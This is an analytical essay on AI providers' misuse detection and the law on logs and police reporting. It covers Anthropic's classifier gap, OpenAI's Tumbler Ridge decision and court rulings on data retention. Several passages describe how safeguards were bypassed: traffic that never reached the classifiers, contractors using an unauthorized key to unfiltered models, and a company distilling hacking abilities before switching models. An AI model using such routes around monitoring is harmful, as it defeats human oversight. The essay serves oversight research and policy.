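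The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and that many of the vendors' checks could not have stopped even relatively unsophisticated attackers. Anthropic thinks that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of these vendors. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. The gap was still open when Anthropic published its previous risk report in February, and that report had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk.

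The later review is a rare published example of detecting misuse in stages. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's teams had produced 757 of these, and 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the safeguard tests. The worst they found was a handful of conversations that could have had both good and harmful uses.

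Sixty-two transcripts among 133 million exchanges is about 5 per 10 million, compared with 9 per 10 million in the earlier example. The rate per conversation must be higher, because a transcript can contain many exchanges. Most of the improvement came from knowing who the users were. This let Anthropic set aside 95% of the flagged transcripts while reading no more than a sample of them, which it couldn't have done with users it didn't know.

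The review also can't show how much Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic could find out by counting how many of the transcripts that testers had deliberately made dangerous were among the 378.

Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short, but that other gaps it doesn't know about are now more likely. In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) agrees and considers the length and scale of the failure as worrying as the mistake itself. The commentary adds that if someone got past the classifiers, there is a good chance they avoided them altogether rather than fooling them.

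A provider should therefore test whether all its traffic reaches the classifier, because even a better classifier can't detect misuse in traffic it never receives. Providers count every request for billing, so they could compare that total with the number of classifier results and investigate any difference. This comparison doesn't require access to the text, and it might have exposed a gap of 133 million exchanges within days.

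### What the missing cases could mean

Threat reports contain only the misuse that a company found and chose to publish. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel, so nobody can use them to estimate how common each kind of misuse is or what share of it Anthropic catches.

The same problem affects Anthropic's finding of almost no misuse of Claude Fable and Mythos. This may be partly because people had limited opportunity to misuse them. Fable was available for less than three of the nine months that the September report covers, and only approved partners could use Mythos.

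There is some direct evidence that the safeguards deter people. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to extract Fable's hacking abilities, gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results, and moved to an older Claude model and another US company's best model. A researcher who planned risky experiments with bird flu used only Anthropic's weakest class of models, because the classifiers on stronger ones block such work. In both cases the safeguards protected the strongest model but the activity continued on other models, so fewer cases on Fable might mean more cases elsewhere.

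Anthropic may also have missed some misuse. In April 2026, an outsider told the company that a few contractors at its vendors had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work. The Next Web reports that for about two weeks these models included Mythos Preview, an earlier member of the Mythos family, without biological classifiers. Anthropic closed the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it had been open for several weeks. According to thezvi, Anthropic's later review of the logs suggested that the risk was low.

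A provider could estimate what it misses by comparing two ways of finding misuse, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark the fish from one catch, release them and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose that in a year a provider's software finds 40 harmful operations and outsiders report 20, of which the software had already found 5. If the two methods are independent, the software catches about a quarter of all operations, because it caught a quarter of those the outsiders reported. The estimated total is

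40 × 20 ÷ 5 = 160

The provider would know about 55 operations and have missed about 105. The true number would probably be higher, because large, careless operations are easier for both methods to find, which makes the overlap too big. To make the estimate, a provider needs to record how it first learned of each case. Anthropic published this for the radio station but not for GTG-20006.

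## Acting on a flag: suspension, sharing and reports to the police

Once a provider's staff have confirmed a flag, they have to decide what to do about the user. They can refuse the request and take no further action, warn the user, suspend the account, alert other companies or tell the police. The later steps may prevent more harm, but they also do more damage if the staff are wrong.

### Refusing, warning and suspending

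A refusal takes effect before the user gets anything, and the provider doesn't need to know who the user is. If the refusal is a mistake, the user loses only an answer. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), ChatGPT declined to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same person asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations, and OpenAI concluded that the effort was large and sustained. Leaving an account open after a refusal can therefore help investigators, but it also lets the user rephrase the request until one version works.

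OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists warnings among its measures. A warning may be enough to stop a teenager who is testing the limits, but a determined criminal also learns from it which requests to disguise.

OpenAI announced some intermediate steps in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will answer more cautiously when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence. It will also be able to end a chat if the user seems fixated on hurting someone, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. These steps suit doubtful cases because OpenAI can easily undo them. But ending a chat may cut off someone whom ChatGPT was persuading to get help.

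OpenAI also notifies parents if it deactivates their teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence. A parent may know whether there is a gun in the house, which a reviewer can't learn from a transcript. But the alert works only if the parent and teenager have linked their accounts, and some teenagers are angry because a parent is violent.

Suspension is very common. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, so about 11% of appeals succeeded, up from 3.3%. Anthropic may have started banning people on weaker evidence or become more willing to admit mistakes.

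De Mello Barreto (2025) points out in *Balancing Safety and Privacy* that banned users can move to another company's model, or use several models from the start to avoid detection. When a banned user moves, the new company has no record of what they did before, and the company that banned them can no longer see what they are planning.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then shot herself. The dead included five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

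OpenAI had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers. They banned it for breaking OpenAI's rules but did not tell the police, because they found no "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a police report.

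O'Leary did not describe the messages. OpenAI's critics and people suing it have given more detailed accounts. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a memo from McGill University to Canadian ministers, Owen and Hayes (2026) wrote that OpenAI's systems had flagged the conversations several times in June 2025 and that employees had debated whether to tell Canadian police. *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a lawsuit in California alleges OpenAI rejected two recommendations to tell them. *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter* (Global News) describes a 90-page complaint that quotes from the conversations. These are allegations, and OpenAI maintains that the case did not meet its threshold.

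By either side's version of events, detection worked. Software flagged one account among hundreds of millions, and the people who read it recognised that it broke the rules. But the ban could not affect the attacker's plans or her access to weapons, and it did not keep her off ChatGPT. After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching returning offenders had missed. The police could have visited her home or spoken to her family, but OpenAI had not told them about the conversations.

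Nobody can know whether a report would have saved the eight people. The police might have reached the same conclusion as OpenAI's reviewers, or visited once and found nothing, but they would have had eight months to investigate.

Those eight months are also a problem for any rule that depends on imminence. The reviewers were right that no attack was imminent, in the ordinary sense of the word, in June 2025. Such a rule can catch someone who announces an attack for the next morning, but it fails when someone thinks about an attack for most of a year. By the time the attack is imminent, a banned user may be using a different model or none at all.

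### What OpenAI and Canada changed

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria "several months ago". Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and OpenAI can report a user even if they have not mentioned a target, a method and a date. Under the new criteria, it would report the account it banned in June 2025.

Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer. The date matters because, if OpenAI changed the criteria before the shooting, it could have applied them to accounts it had already banned. In March, Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to send it to the national police (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Such a review makes sense whenever a company lowers its threshold, but it is possible only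 if the company has kept the messages.

OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", as Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports.

Canadian ministers were initially unimpressed, and the justice minister threatened new legislation if OpenAI didn't change quickly, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. In June the federal government introduced Bill C-34. The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) says the bill would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and set up crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill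 but thought it fell short, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

The province has since sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police, as Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports. It has also asked for a change to Canada's Criminal Code, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

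Outsiders still can't properly judge OpenAI's decision, because OpenAI holds most of the evidence. In February, British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked for the company's policies and details of the attacker's interactions with its applications. OpenAI did not comply, so the commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce the information. OpenAI is challenging the order in court.

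### Reports about people who may be innocent

OpenAI made more than 200 reports to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or slightly over two a day. It did not reveal which countries received them, how many led to arrests or how many it had made in earlier quarters (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). By comparison, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests for user data from governments in the first half of the year. OpenAI now seems to report emergencies to the authorities much more often than it receives emergency requests from them.

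OpenAI says its reports are helping to disrupt violent plots. One of its two examples is the arrest of a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. According to InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a BBC report, the man exchanged messages with ChatGPT for almost two months about wanting to kill people. In one, he wrote that he had offered someone money to kill him and his eight-year-old son.

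OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. State police received the information on June 16 and arrested the man on June 19. They believed he planned to kill his son by June 20. They found a rope tied into a noose and four bottles of unidentified substances. A senior officer said everything OpenAI had reported was true. The man's lawyer says his client was talking nonsense to a chatbot and had committed no crime.

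A court released him after 54 days with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. Demirel (2026), in *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI’ı harekete geçirdi*, attributes his release to delays in the investigation. He had not been charged by late September.

This case is disputed, so it can't be counted as either a prevented murder or a false report. The police may have prevented a murder, which is hard to prove because it never happened, or a man may have spent 54 days in custody only because of things he typed. Counting reports or arrests doesn't distinguish between these outcomes. It would be more useful for OpenAI to publish how many reports the police considered credible after investigating them, and how many they dropped.

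The lawyer also complains that OpenAI gave investigators the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. The complaint is reasonable whatever the truth about the farmer, because replies can show whether a user was planning something, writing fiction or following a suggestion from the model. A report should therefore contain both sides of the conversation.

A company can also report the wrong person to the police. If an intruder typed threats into someone else's account, the company's records would link those threats to the account's owner, as with the stolen API keys described earlier. Someone could even break into an enemy's account and type threats to send armed police to the enemy's home. A reviewer should therefore check for signs of a takeover, such as a login from an unfamiliar device, before giving the police a name.

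Frequent reports may also discourage people from asking for help. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may stop mentioning them to a chatbot that could have suggested seeing a doctor.

### Testing the thresholds on a borderline case

In one hypothetical case, a user spends three weeks asking for stories about a student who attacks a school much like the user's own. The user asks how long police take to reach small towns and mentions an uncle who owns rifles. The user names no victim or date and says the stories are for a novel.

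The table shows how several thresholds apply to this case. The first comes from an earlier OpenAI policy, quoted in TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets out the current policy, and de Mello Barreto describes the US law on emergencies.

| Rule | What it requires | Would the company report the user? |
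|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's earlier published policy | "An imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" | No |
| OpenAI's threshold in the Tumbler Ridge case | "Credible and imminent planning" | Probably not |
| OpenAI's current policy | "An imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user doesn't state a target, method and date | Unclear |
| US law on emergency disclosure | A reasonable belief in immediate danger of death or serious injury | The law allows a report only if the company holds this belief |

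OpenAI's current policy is the hardest to apply. It no longer requires the details that the user left out, but the risk must still be imminent, and nothing in the example suggests an attack this week. Yet OpenAI says it would now report the Tumbler Ridge account, whose owner did not attack for eight months. Either the messages contained signs of urgency that OpenAI has not made public, or its reviewers now interpret "imminent" very loosely, in which case they would probably report the imagined novelist too.

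OpenAI can use weaker wording in a report to the authorities than in its published threshold. Correio do Brasil's *ChatGPT capta conversas sobre possível atentado contra o presidente* (2026) describes a report about conversations mentioning a possible attack on Brazil's president. OpenAI told the authorities it had reasonable grounds to believe the conversations involved a "possible emergency" with a risk of death or serious injury.

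A lower threshold would catch more people who plan slowly. But most people who write violent stories never hurt anyone, so most of the additional reports would be about harmless users. A lower threshold could also create a legal problem in the US, where a company can't rely on the emergency exception unless it believes the danger is immediate. The company might instead rely on the user's consent to its privacy policy, but de Mello Barreto notes that people often question whether that is legally sufficient.

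A company could instead use two thresholds, calling the police when it believes an attack is imminent and passing less urgent cases to a local crisis team of mental health workers. The imagined novelist would then get a visit from a nurse, which would be unpleasant but much less dangerous than an armed raid. This would work only where the user's area has such a team, and the company would still be telling strangers about a private conversation.

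Anthropic's transparency page gives the number of bans and child-safety reports, but not the number of reports about planned violence or the threshold for making them.

### Telling other companies

Sharing works best for known images of child abuse, because companies can exchange digital fingerprints of the images without revealing anything about innocent users. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) says the company uses blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and a classifier from Thorn, a US nonprofit. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 2026) links to Lantern, a programme in which technology companies exchange signals about accounts that break their child-safety rules.

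For other kinds of misuse, OpenAI lists the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large AI developers, among its partners. OpenAI doesn't say how many warnings it has sent or received through the group, or whether any of them led another company to ban someone. Most of the sharing that outsiders can see is in threat reports, which often appear months after the attack. These reports can also leave out details that another company would need, as Anthropic's 2025 report on the Chinese espionage campaign did.

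Companies could share more about attackers' equipment at little risk to the public. Knowing which internet addresses control malware helps every provider, and blocking one by mistake causes limited harm. A list of banned people is much riskier, because one company's error could shut someone out of every major model. If Anthropic had shared all its bans in the first half of 2026, it would have had to ask its competitors to correct 42,000 entries. A shared list would therefore need a way to appeal, an expiry date for each entry and a rule that each company checks the evidence for itself.

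Even a correct list of users banned for violence would be of limited use. A company that learns a rival banned someone for "violent activity" can't tell whether that person wrote a tasteless story or planned a massacre unless the rival also shares the conversation.

De Mello Barreto sees a need for a central reporting system that would alert developers to users who move between models. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, would have required developers to report AI safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours of discovering them.

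### A duty to report but not to search

US law already requires online providers that find child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (18 U.S.C. § 2258A), but it doesn't require them to look for it. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent the center 126,597 reports and Anthropic sent 15,079. These totals depend on how many people use each service, what they can upload and how hard the company looks, as well as on the amount of misuse, so they don't show how much criminals misuse ChatGPT compared with Claude.

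The law does not require companies to search, partly because such a requirement could endanger prosecutions. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution limits searches by the government but not by private companies. If the government forced a company to search everyone's files, a defendant could argue that the company had acted for the government without a warrant, and ask the court to throw out the evidence. In *United States v. Rosenow*, a federal appeals court rejected a challenge to section 2258A because "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching".

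De Mello Barreto objects that a company can avoid having anything to report by not looking for misuse. It could also make looking impossible, for example by running models on users' own devices or by using encryption that lets a model process text the company can't read. Meta reports abuse material it finds on public Facebook feeds, but WhatsApp's encryption prevents it from finding such material in private messages.

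The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits may strengthen this incentive. British Columbia's case relies on OpenAI having flagged the conversations, whereas a company that had never checked them could say it knew nothing.

In reply, supporters of a reporting-only duty can point out that OpenAI and Anthropic search for abuse material voluntarily and together made more than 140,000 reports in six months. Few companies want a reputation for hosting such material, and matching known images is inexpensive and rarely wrong.

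This reply is much less convincing for planned violence or biological weapons, where the company has to pay for more difficult checks and judge what a user intends. Each discovery also exposes it to a lawsuit if it decides wrongly. Lawmakers could encourage companies to look by protecting them from these lawsuits. But protecting every company that searches would have covered OpenAI when it found the Tumbler Ridge account and told nobody. It would make more sense to protect companies that report what they find in good faith.

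## Deciding what the law should require

A duty to report misuse achieves little if a company has no records to examine, so some proposals would also require AI companies to keep them. Almost all the recorded conversations would be innocent. In the earlier invented example, people have a billion conversations a day and 100 of them involve serious misuse. A compulsory 30-day log would then hold 30 billion conversations, of which 3,000 would involve serious misuse.

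### The argument for making logs compulsory

The case for a mandate starts from the claim that some misuse is visible only in records of many requests. A provider that keeps such records when its rivals don't will lose customers, so few providers will keep them voluntarily. A rule that binds every provider removes that disadvantage.

OpenAI and Anthropic agree on the claim about misuse, but it is unclear how common such misuse is, so legislators can't tell how much more of it a 30-day log would reveal than a one-day log. Even if the claim is true, the provider doesn't necessarily have to hold the text, because the provider's software could compare requests in a log kept on the customer's own servers.

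An example with invented numbers shows why a provider might not want to be the first to keep logs. Two providers each earn $100 million a year from business customers. Keeping logs costs a provider $2 million, and if only one of them keeps logs, customers worth $20 million move to the other. The table shows what one provider earns, in millions of dollars.

| | Its rival keeps logs | Its rival doesn't |
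|---|---|---|
| It keeps logs | 98 | 78 |
| It doesn't | 120 | 100 |

The provider earns $22 million more without logs, whatever its rival does. If the law requires both to keep logs, each earns $98 million, which is $2 million less than if neither kept them. They earn less because most of the benefit of logging goes to people who would otherwise become victims, which is a common reason for regulating an industry.

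The 2026 dispute over Anthropic's 30-day rule roughly fits this pattern, but the objections came mainly from large businesses. Providers already keep the conversations of people on consumer plans, and some keep business data for longer than Anthropic wanted to. Ansari found that Google documents a standard abuse-monitoring period of 90 days for its Vertex AI service. A mandate would therefore change little for most users of the big providers. It would mainly affect businesses with zero data retention, small hosts of open-weight models that may keep few records, and companies that might otherwise stop logging.

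Opponents can reply that customers could move to providers outside a common rule. If customers worth $5 million to each provider could do so, the penalty would be $7 million, still far below $22 million. A government can also regulate foreign companies that sell to its residents. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies to providers around the world that put AI on the European market, as the law firm Cooley explains. But no rule for providers covers a person who runs a downloaded model on their own machine.

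The revenue figures also don't show which customers would leave. A bank that dislikes the log will probably complain but stay, because changing suppliers is slow, while a fraud ring can move in an afternoon. If 2% of ordinary customers and half of the misusers left, the provider would still log 98% of the ordinary customers but only half of the misuse. Supporters of logging can answer that misusers who leave must usually settle for a weaker model. The strength of that answer depends on how much better the best closed models are than the ones people can run unobserved.

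A mandate would also affect people who do nothing wrong. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, compares a chat thread to a handwritten diary and warns that without privacy protections people will hesitate to use AI to learn or to seek help. Someone who dislikes a company's logging today can look for a provider that doesn't keep logs. A universal mandate would remove that option, so companies would no longer lose customers to providers that don't log.

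### The Bank Secrecy Act as a model

The US Congress faced a similar problem with banks in 1970. Banks had traditionally photocopied their customers' cheques, but some larger ones had stopped or cut back, and Congress feared that investigators would lose evidence. It therefore passed the Bank Secrecy Act, which allowed the Treasury to require every bank to keep records.

In *California Bankers Assn. v. Shultz* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court decided whether the Treasury's record-keeping and reporting rules for banks were constitutional. The rules required banks to record who their customers were, keep copies of most cheques over $100, and report cash transactions over $10,000 to the government. Investigators could get the stored records only through existing legal process, such as a subpoena.

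Banks, customers and the American Civil Liberties Union argued that the law turned banks into government agents who seized their customers' papers. A lower court upheld the record-keeping but struck down the reports on domestic transactions, because the wording of the Act would have let the Treasury demand details of nearly every payment. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld both requirements by six votes to three. It judged the rules the Treasury had actually written, and remarked that record-keeping requirements were "scarcely a novelty", since taxpayers had long had to keep records.

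De Mello Barreto, writing for the Institute for Law & AI in March 2025, identifies three reasons in the decision. The government had no direct access without legal process, the rules covered specific kinds of transactions, and the records had a clear connection to legitimate law enforcement. The Court also pointed out that a bank is a party to its customers' transactions. This supports the comparison with AI, because a provider's model writes one side of every conversation, whereas a phone company only carries its customers' words.

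De Mello Barreto suggests that an AI law could copy these features. It would cover only catastrophic misuse, such as making biological weapons or hacking critical infrastructure, and the government would need legal process to see the records. Because conversations are more intimate than cheques, de Mello Barreto also lists safeguards that the Bank Secrecy Act lacks:

- Automated systems would look only for indicators of catastrophic misuse that had been defined in advance.
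- Companies could not send unflagged conversations to the government in bulk.
- Companies would delete the data after a fixed period unless a warrant preserved it.
- Police could not use the data for other purposes, even if they came across evidence of a lesser crime.
- Independent boards would check that monitoring did not spread, and users could sue over improper access.

De Mello Barreto offers these as possibilities, not a draft law. They leave open the most practical question, which is whether a company must store everyone's text so that software can search it for patterns later, or only the text that software has already flagged.

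The history of bank records also shows how a law that begins with narrow records can grow into general monitoring, especially once companies have built the systems for it. In 1976, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* that depositors had no constitutional interest in their bank's records, so a subpoena was enough to obtain them. Congress restored some protection by statute two years later. In the 1990s it added a duty to report suspicious transactions, which requires banks to judge their customers as well as keep records on them. According to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, banks and other firms filed about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year.

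### Why prompts may deserve more protection than cheques

*Miller* rests on the third-party doctrine, the idea that a person who voluntarily gives information to a company accepts that the company may pass it to the government. If the doctrine covered AI conversations, police could obtain a compulsory log as easily as bank statements, unless a statute protected the log.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the doctrine. Police did not have a warrant based on probable cause when they obtained records of where a robbery suspect's phone had been. The Supreme Court held that they needed one, because the records revealed so much about the suspect's life and people can hardly avoid creating them.

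The U.S. Supreme Court went further in June in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police looking for a bank robber had asked Google which phones were within 150 metres of the bank around the time of the robbery. Google had the answer because more than 500 million users had turned on a service that recorded their location about every two minutes. The Court held that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do", rejecting the government's argument that those users had chosen to share the information.

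Before *Chatrie*, de Mello Barreto applied three factors from *Carpenter* to AI conversations. *Chatrie* strengthens the argument for protection on all three.

| Factor | De Mello Barreto's assessment in 2025 | What *Chatrie* adds |
|---|---|---|
| How revealing the records are | Conversations can directly expose intimate thoughts | The Court likened location records to emails and documents, which users see as their own |
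| How much they cover | ChatGPT was approaching the reach of mobile phones | Even two hours of records are protected |
| Whether people can avoid creating them | The weakest point, because people choose to type each question | Choosing to turn on a service doesn't forfeit protection |

*Chatrie* did not decide anything about chatbots. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), published a few weeks earlier, found no federal court decision on whether users can reasonably expect their chat histories to be private. The lawyer Fallon notes that Pennsylvania's highest court had recently held that people generally cannot reasonably expect ordinary Google searches to be private. The design of a service may matter too. Lawyers on a panel summarised by Perkins Coie thought that a user who lets several plug-ins and agents see a conversation might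 have a weaker claim to privacy.

Even if prompts are fully protected, a logging mandate could survive. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* concern police obtaining records, and a law that made companies keep logs could require a warrant before police obtained them. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that let police inspect hotels' guest registers on demand, but it left in place the duty to keep the registers. The main opposing argument comes from Justice Marshall's dissent in *Shultz*. He argued that when the government forces an unwilling bank to copy a customer's cheques, the copying is already a seizure, whoever reads the copies later. No court has yet had to apply this argument to conversations, for which it is stronger than for cheques.

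The *Chatrie* opinion also notes that in July 2025 Google moved location histories from its own servers to users' devices. Google says it can no longer answer this kind of warrant. It had received its first one in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. If the law had required Google to keep the histories, Google could not have protected its users this way.

### When a company searches for the government

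Because the Fourth Amendment limits only the government, Lu asks when a company's search counts as the government's. If a court decides that the company acted as a government agent, the search has to meet the same standards as a police search.

US courts use several tests to decide whether a company's search counts as a government search. Some courts consider whether the government knew about the search and whether the company mainly meant to help the police. Others consider whether the government compelled the search. Courts have usually treated companies' voluntary searches for child sexual abuse material as private. In one case, it was enough for Facebook to state that it had an independent business reason to search.

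Lu writes about compute providers, which would find this much harder. Amazon, Microsoft and Google promise not to look at their cloud customers' data, and offer encryption that can prevent them from doing so. If a new law made them inspect the data, they could hardly claim that they had already wanted to. Model providers could make that claim more easily, because OpenAI and Anthropic already scan prompts to enforce their own rules.

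Legally requiring the scanning in de Mello Barreto's list could create the same problem as requiring companies to search for child abuse material. Companies could still close accounts because of what they found, but prosecutors might be unable to use the evidence.

There may be a way around this. US courts allow some searches without individual suspicion when the purpose goes beyond ordinary crime-fighting, as at airport checkpoints. A compulsory scan that looked only for attempts to build a biological weapon, with results that police couldn't use for other crimes, would be more likely to qualify for this exception than a scan for fraud. So the limits on use in de Mello Barreto's list, which protect privacy, may also help the law survive a court challenge.

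If the law requires companies to report misuse, police may also need a warrant to look at what the companies send. Lu describes a disagreement between federal appeals courts about files that software flags and no employee opens. Two have held that police need a warrant to look at such files, and two have held that they don't. One of the courts that require a warrant covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. The law could avoid the problem by requiring staff to read each flagged conversation before reporting it, but company employees would then read more private conversations, most of them flagged by mistake.

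### Encryption and compelled code

Lu argues that people who encrypt their data have a stronger claim to privacy, much like someone who locks a briefcase before leaving it with a hotel. The legal scholar Orin Kerr had argued against this view in 2001, comparing encryption to writing in a foreign language, which doesn't stop the police from translating a letter they already lawfully hold. Lu replies that the Supreme Court has since paid much more attention to how people use technology, and *Chatrie* has strengthened that reply.

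A mandate could also violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to force people to speak. The government can usually make a business disclose facts that are uncontroversial and not too burdensome to report. The number of tokens an account used last month would probably qualify. Lu expects courts to examine more strictly a duty to report judgements, such as whether a customer's model could help with cyberattacks.

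Lu argues that forcing a company to write decryption software is compelled speech. In 2016 a judge ordered Apple to help the FBI get into a mass shooter's iPhone, and Apple objected partly on this ground. The FBI found another way in, so the courts never settled the matter. Some judges have treated encryption code as protected expression, but those cases involved academics who wanted to publish it. Critics reply that code inside a product mostly performs a function. Lu answers that a cloud company's encryption also expresses its public commitment to privacy, and that requiring a backdoor into every customer's data would be far broader than ordering a company to open one phone. The point about breadth seems stronger than the claim that security software is a statement of opinion.

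These arguments matter for AI logs because some newer designs keep text where the provider's staff can't read it. A law that required a copy the provider could read would ban those designs or force companies to break them.

Lu concludes that a law is legally safest if it requires only usage metrics, such as the amount of computing, the time and the payment details, and not content. The Supreme Court held in 1979 that the numbers a person dials lack the protection given to the words of a call, and Lu expects courts to treat computing records similarly. Lu acknowledges a trade-off between what is legally easy and what is useful. Only the text reveals dangerous advice, so the legally safest law would be almost useless against biological weapons, the misuse that most people would cite to justify a mandate.

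### European rulings against blanket retention

For more than a decade, European judges have ruled on laws that make companies keep records about everyone. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down an EU directive that required phone and internet companies to keep metadata for six months to two years. The judges objected that the directive covered people with no connection to any crime and did too little to restrict who could see the data. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the court applied the same reasoning to national laws.

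In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court set out what a government may do instead:

- It may order general retention for a limited time if it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable, and a court or independent body can review the order.
- It may require companies to keep data on particular groups of people or places for objective reasons connected with serious crime.
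- It may require companies to keep the internet addresses from which people connect, for a limited period.
- It may order a company to preserve data that it already holds, sometimes called a "quick freeze".

The same judgment extended the ban on general retention to companies that host online services, so an AI provider probably couldn't avoid the ban by arguing that it isn't a phone company. Shortening the retention period may not avoid it either. In *SpaceNet* (2022), the Court rejected a German law that required companies to keep location data for only four weeks and other metadata for ten weeks.

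A compulsory 30-day log of prompts would be kept slightly longer than Germany's location records and would also contain people's words. When the Court struck down the directive in 2014, it counted in the directive's favour that companies did not have to keep the content of messages. The closest comparison is *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), in which the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, condemned a Russian law that made messaging services store the content of all messages for six months and help the security services decrypt them.

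A government could try to distinguish AI logs from these cases, since a model provider takes part in the conversation and the law could restrict access much more tightly than Russia's did. Even so, an EU country that ordered providers to keep everyone's prompts to fight ordinary crime would probably lose in court. It would have a better chance with a temporary order after a serious AI-assisted attack, or with a duty to preserve the records of particular accounts.

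These rulings limit what governments can demand. A company that chooses to keep logs has to comply with data protection law, which requires a good reason for keeping personal data. Protecting a service from abuse can be one, so a European provider may be free to keep a 30-day log that its government couldn't lawfully impose.

### What existing laws require

EU law already makes companies keep AI logs, but these logs are meant to reveal faults in AI systems. *Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. High-risk uses include choosing job applicants, judging creditworthiness and marking exams. The logs must help people recognise when a system has become dangerous or has changed substantially, check how it performs after sale, and monitor its everyday operation.

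For a system that ranks job applicants, such a log might show which version ranked an applicant, when, and whether a manager overruled it. Article 12 is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. For these, the log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result.

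Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* notes that the Act doesn't prescribe a format, and warns that a company may later have to prove that nobody altered its logs.

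These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The Data Protection Report (2026) explains that the delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to publish the technical standards.

A general chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because someone could use it to plan a crime. The Act has separate duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, including tracking and reporting serious incidents, but not keeping prompts. Ansari compared the Act's computing threshold with a former US order and emerging British rules, and found that all three base their duties on the computing used in training, not inference.

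Logs of a system's operation and logs for catching misuse benefit different people. A rejected applicant might use a hiring log to show that the system discriminated, while a misuse log is evidence against the person it describes. But the same record can serve both purposes. A full transcript of an AI agent's work could show that the agent deleted files by mistake, or that its user told it to break into a network. A law that requires logs for safety therefore needs to specify whether police may use them for anything else.

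China comes closest to requiring logs aimed at users. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. Rules from 2023 on synthetic content require providers to verify users' identities and keep logs. Under separate 2023 rules on generative AI, a provider that discovers someone using its service for illegal activity must keep the relevant records, report to the authorities and act against the user, for example by suspending the service. Since September 2025, providers have also had to keep logs for at least six months about users who ask for AI-generated content without a visible label.

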